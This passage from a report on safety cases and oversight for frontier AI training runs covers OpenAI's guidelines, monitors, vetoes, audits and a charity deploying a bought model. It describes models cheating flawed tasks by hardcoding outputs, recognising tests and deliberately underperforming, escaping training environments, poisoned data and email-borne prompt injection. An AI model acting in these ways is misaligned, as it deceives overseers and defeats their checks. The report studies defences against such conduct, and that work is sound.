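| The team tunes the graders | Rewards for answers that only look good |
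| AI agents find and repair flawed training tasks | Tasks that a model can pass by cheating |
| The team tracks whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them | Test results that look too good |
| Layers of barriers around the model, attacked regularly by testers | Escape from the training environment |
| Tamper-proof records of what the model did | Evidence that is missing after an incident |
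| A monitor that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour | Misbehaviour during the run |

A flawed task might ask the model to write a sorting program but test the program on only one list. The model can then earn full marks by printing that list in the right order. If this happens often, training rewards cheating in general. An agent can look for such flaws by trying to pass each task dishonestly and reporting the ones where it succeeds.

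Human review alone isn't enough. If a run uses 100,000 tasks and people check 300 at random without finding a flaw, up to about 1,000 flawed tasks could remain. But people still need to check the agent, because an agent built on a similar model may overlook the same tricks.

IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to easily identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing data or grading answers, so that they can undo its effects. The experiment with the number sequences strongly supports this rule, because a team that has no record of which examples came from the faulty model can't rely on reading them to find out.

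### A written dissent, vetoes and automatic pauses

The organisational rules resemble the gates in the stop-sign plan, with the useful addition of a written dissent. Once the safety case is finished, a member of staff outside the training team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately and reports on both. (This person is described only as "another team member", so they may in practice be close to the training team.) The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one reviewer can veto the run.

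Reviewers who all read the same document may miss the same problems it misses, in which case three vetoes protect little better than one. The dissent matters because it gives reviewers another source to read.

All the reviewers work for the company, and at least one of them is also responsible for its research. OpenAI tries to address this by making the leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by counting both in their performance reviews. Whether that outweighs the reward for finishing a model on time depends on how much each counts, which the published rules don't specify.

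A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. This is useful overnight, when there may be nobody to make a decision. However, someone can acknowledge an alert with one click, and the run can then continue. A safety assurance plan that copies the rule should also require a written reason, and a second person's agreement if the run is to continue. The guidelines are stricter about newly discovered security holes. If one could invalidate a safety case, a prepared procedure for pausing all affected runs must start immediately.

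After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by removing parts of the training or repeating training from an earlier point. OpenAI would publish the findings once the investigation ends and tell affected third parties as soon as possible. Such experiments on every affected model would have made it easier to judge the earlier cases of sycophancy in GPT-4o and of graders accidentally seeing the model's reasoning.

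### What is in force

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Wide monitoring, with staff expected to pause suspicious activity | In use since August 2026 |
| Dissent, individual vetoes and automatic pauses | OpenAI was introducing them internally in September 2026 |
| A common framework for the documents | OpenAI was still writing it in September 2026 |
| Review before a model passes from research to use by staff, and again before release | In force by November 2026 |
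| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | Aspiration |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes programs that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In August it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. This is stronger evidence than a written rule that the company will stop a run.

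When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, it had already introduced safety cases and required a review at each step from research to release. There is no agreed measure of the quality of those cases. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to achieve because each generation of models brings new abilities.

The law requires hardly any of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers models that the company has released. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI (2026) notes that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires, so it could presumably drop them.

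Britain has not filled the gap. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, warns that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself", and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI wants to work out best practice with developers, which could later feed into formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. A British developer could therefore train a dangerous model without any safety case and not break an AISI rule. A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including legal powers to gain access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on training, and a power to stop.

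### Two proposals for the argument itself

Researchers have proposed several structures for the safety documents of a training run, but the proposals differ even on where to start. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for the most advanced models "nascent".

The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") starts from the system in use. It has four parts, and a hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' notes might fill them like this:

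- Ethics: who gains and who bears the risk, and whether patients accept the trade-off.
- The whole system: what happens if a summary leaves out an allergy, and whether a pharmacist would notice.
- Models built for one purpose: an AMLAS argument for a separate program that searches notes for allergies.
- General-purpose models: the language model's dangerous abilities, the safeguards against them, and results from outside testers.

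Habli and colleagues criticise work on advanced models for looking at abilities in isolation. For example, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen does harm only if someone with bad intentions and a laboratory uses it. This argument is right for a model that answers questions, but less convincing for an agent in training, which can act on other computers before it has any users. For such an agent, the training environment has to count as the system in use.

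Lee and colleagues instead offer types of claim, argument and evidence, with templates for combining them. One of their four patterns covers tasks without an agreed right answer, for which developers argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues admit that this argument is weaker because often nobody certified the old system either.

The comparison also needs a large sample. If doctors' summaries leave out something important in 2% of cases and the model's in 1.5%, a study needs about 10,800 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 from each, it would very likely find no significant difference, and a careless writer could present that result as proof that the model is no worse.

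Their other patterns cover discovering abilities through tests, keeping the case current as the model changes, and setting thresholds for acceptable risk. Claims about abilities, such as "this model cannot break out of its test environment", are probably the most useful for a training run. They are also easy to get wrong, because the model may fail a test when the testers gave it poor tools or when it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The case has to include evidence against both possibilities.

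### Can a developer's own case be trusted?

The developer knows most about its training runs and has the most to lose from stopping them. In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* reported that two employees had warned executives about security by email months before the incidents. The executives told them that tests had to move as fast as possible to release models on time. Outside researchers also found security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports. A written dissent and a veto would have given the two employees a formal way to object, but the executives who overruled them might have held the veto.

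Staff may also be afraid to use such a procedure. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped to lead its work on safety cases. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that safety work depends on close contact with independent experts and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute. Still, staff who write a dissent have to believe that criticism is safe, and the company's rules alone can't convince them of that.

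Westover (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that no one knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers under pressure to proceed would therefore rely on loose judgement and approve a dangerous model. The Nimrod safety case partly supports this worry. Westover also objects that blocking dangerous releases comes too late, since someone can steal a model or the methods behind it before release. He proposes restricting the use of AI and computing power in AI research now, while developing a science of risk assessment.

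OpenAI's guidelines partly address the point about timing, because they apply before and during training, but they don't address the point about knowledge. It is sensible to require less of each document. People can check whether the training environment had a route to the internet, whether someone had tested every task by trying to cheat on it, or whether the grader ever received the model's reasoning, even if nobody can prove that a new model is safe. A safety case made of such claims wouldn't show that the model is safe, so its conclusion should state only these narrower claims.

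Outsiders need access to check even those claims. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors get enough access to verify the safety case, and an internal oversight body, such as its Safety and Security Committee, can read it. It matters who these auditors are and what they may look at. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of a developer's 100,000 tasks and finds no flaws. That result is evidence about the other 99,700 if the auditor drew the 300 from the complete list, but not if the developer selected them.

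GovAI, which published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, also published a paper in September 2026 on "embedded assessments", in which outside assessors work inside the company. GovAI expects these assessors to be better at judging risks that depend on internal systems and practices. OpenAI has since made agreements for such assessments with four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope with them, may remove confidential information and may ask them to delay publication. This arrangement makes a false statement in a safety case much riskier for the company, but it doesn't give the assessors a way to stop a training run or let them report on anything outside the agreed scope.

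A developer's own safety case deserves some trust when it makes specific claims and an outsider has picked the samples. Without outside access, readers cannot tell a thorough case from a selective one.

### Services built on someone else's model

Most firms that use language models never train one. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose AI agent answers questions about donors, searches their records and sends emails. The charity is like a car maker that buys a finished detector, except that the supplier didn't build the model for the charity's use.

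The charity can get some evidence about the data. The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content and, with exceptions for some open models, to give technical documentation to firms that build on them. The summary lists kinds of data and main sources, but it can't rule out 250 poisoned documents or data from a misaligned earlier model. The charity has to ask about those separately and may get no answer.

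| Subject | What to ask the maker for | What the charity has to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Main sources, filters, use of data from other models | Write new test questions that can't have been in the data |
| Training | Known incidents and how the maker investigated them; outside assessors' reports | Test the abilities that its own agent will use |
| Hidden triggers | Which searches the maker ran | Scan the model if the weights are available; limit what the agent can do |
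| Changes | A fixed version, notice of updates, a date of withdrawal | Repeat the tests on a schedule and after every known change |

Testing the model does not cover the whole service, because the charity's instructions, its database and the agent's power to send emails all affect what can go wrong, and the maker has seen none of them. Suppose the charity tells the agent not to disclose confidential information, runs 10,000 tests and sees no leak. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the charity can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of requests cause a leak. At 500 requests a day, that still allows about one leak a week.

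The result also holds only for requests the charity thought of. An instruction in the prompt only influences the model, and a cleverly worded email from outside may influence it more. It is safer to restrict what the agent can do. If it can open only the record of the donor it is dealing with, a successful trick exposes one donor rather than the whole database. If a member of staff approves every email to a new address, an attacker has to fool that person too. These limits are guards in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, and unlike a guard for the stop-sign car, they need no AI.

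A firm that fine-tunes a model it bought takes on part of the maker's job. The experiment with insecure code fine-tuned an ordinary commercial model on 6,000 narrow examples. If the charity trains its agent on old emails to donors, it should test the quality of the agent's emails and also test its answers on unrelated subjects before and after training.

Finally, Lee and colleagues warn that the maker may change the model without notice, which undermines a safety case written for a fixed system. To detect such changes, the charity can run the same 300 questions every night. Suppose the agent normally fails about three of them (1%), and the charity investigates whenever it fails eight or more. If the questions are independent, the charity would get about four false alarms a year and would have about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate to 4% on the first night. The plan should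 name who switches off the agent's access to email after an alarm, and that person must be able to do it without waiting for the maker to reply.
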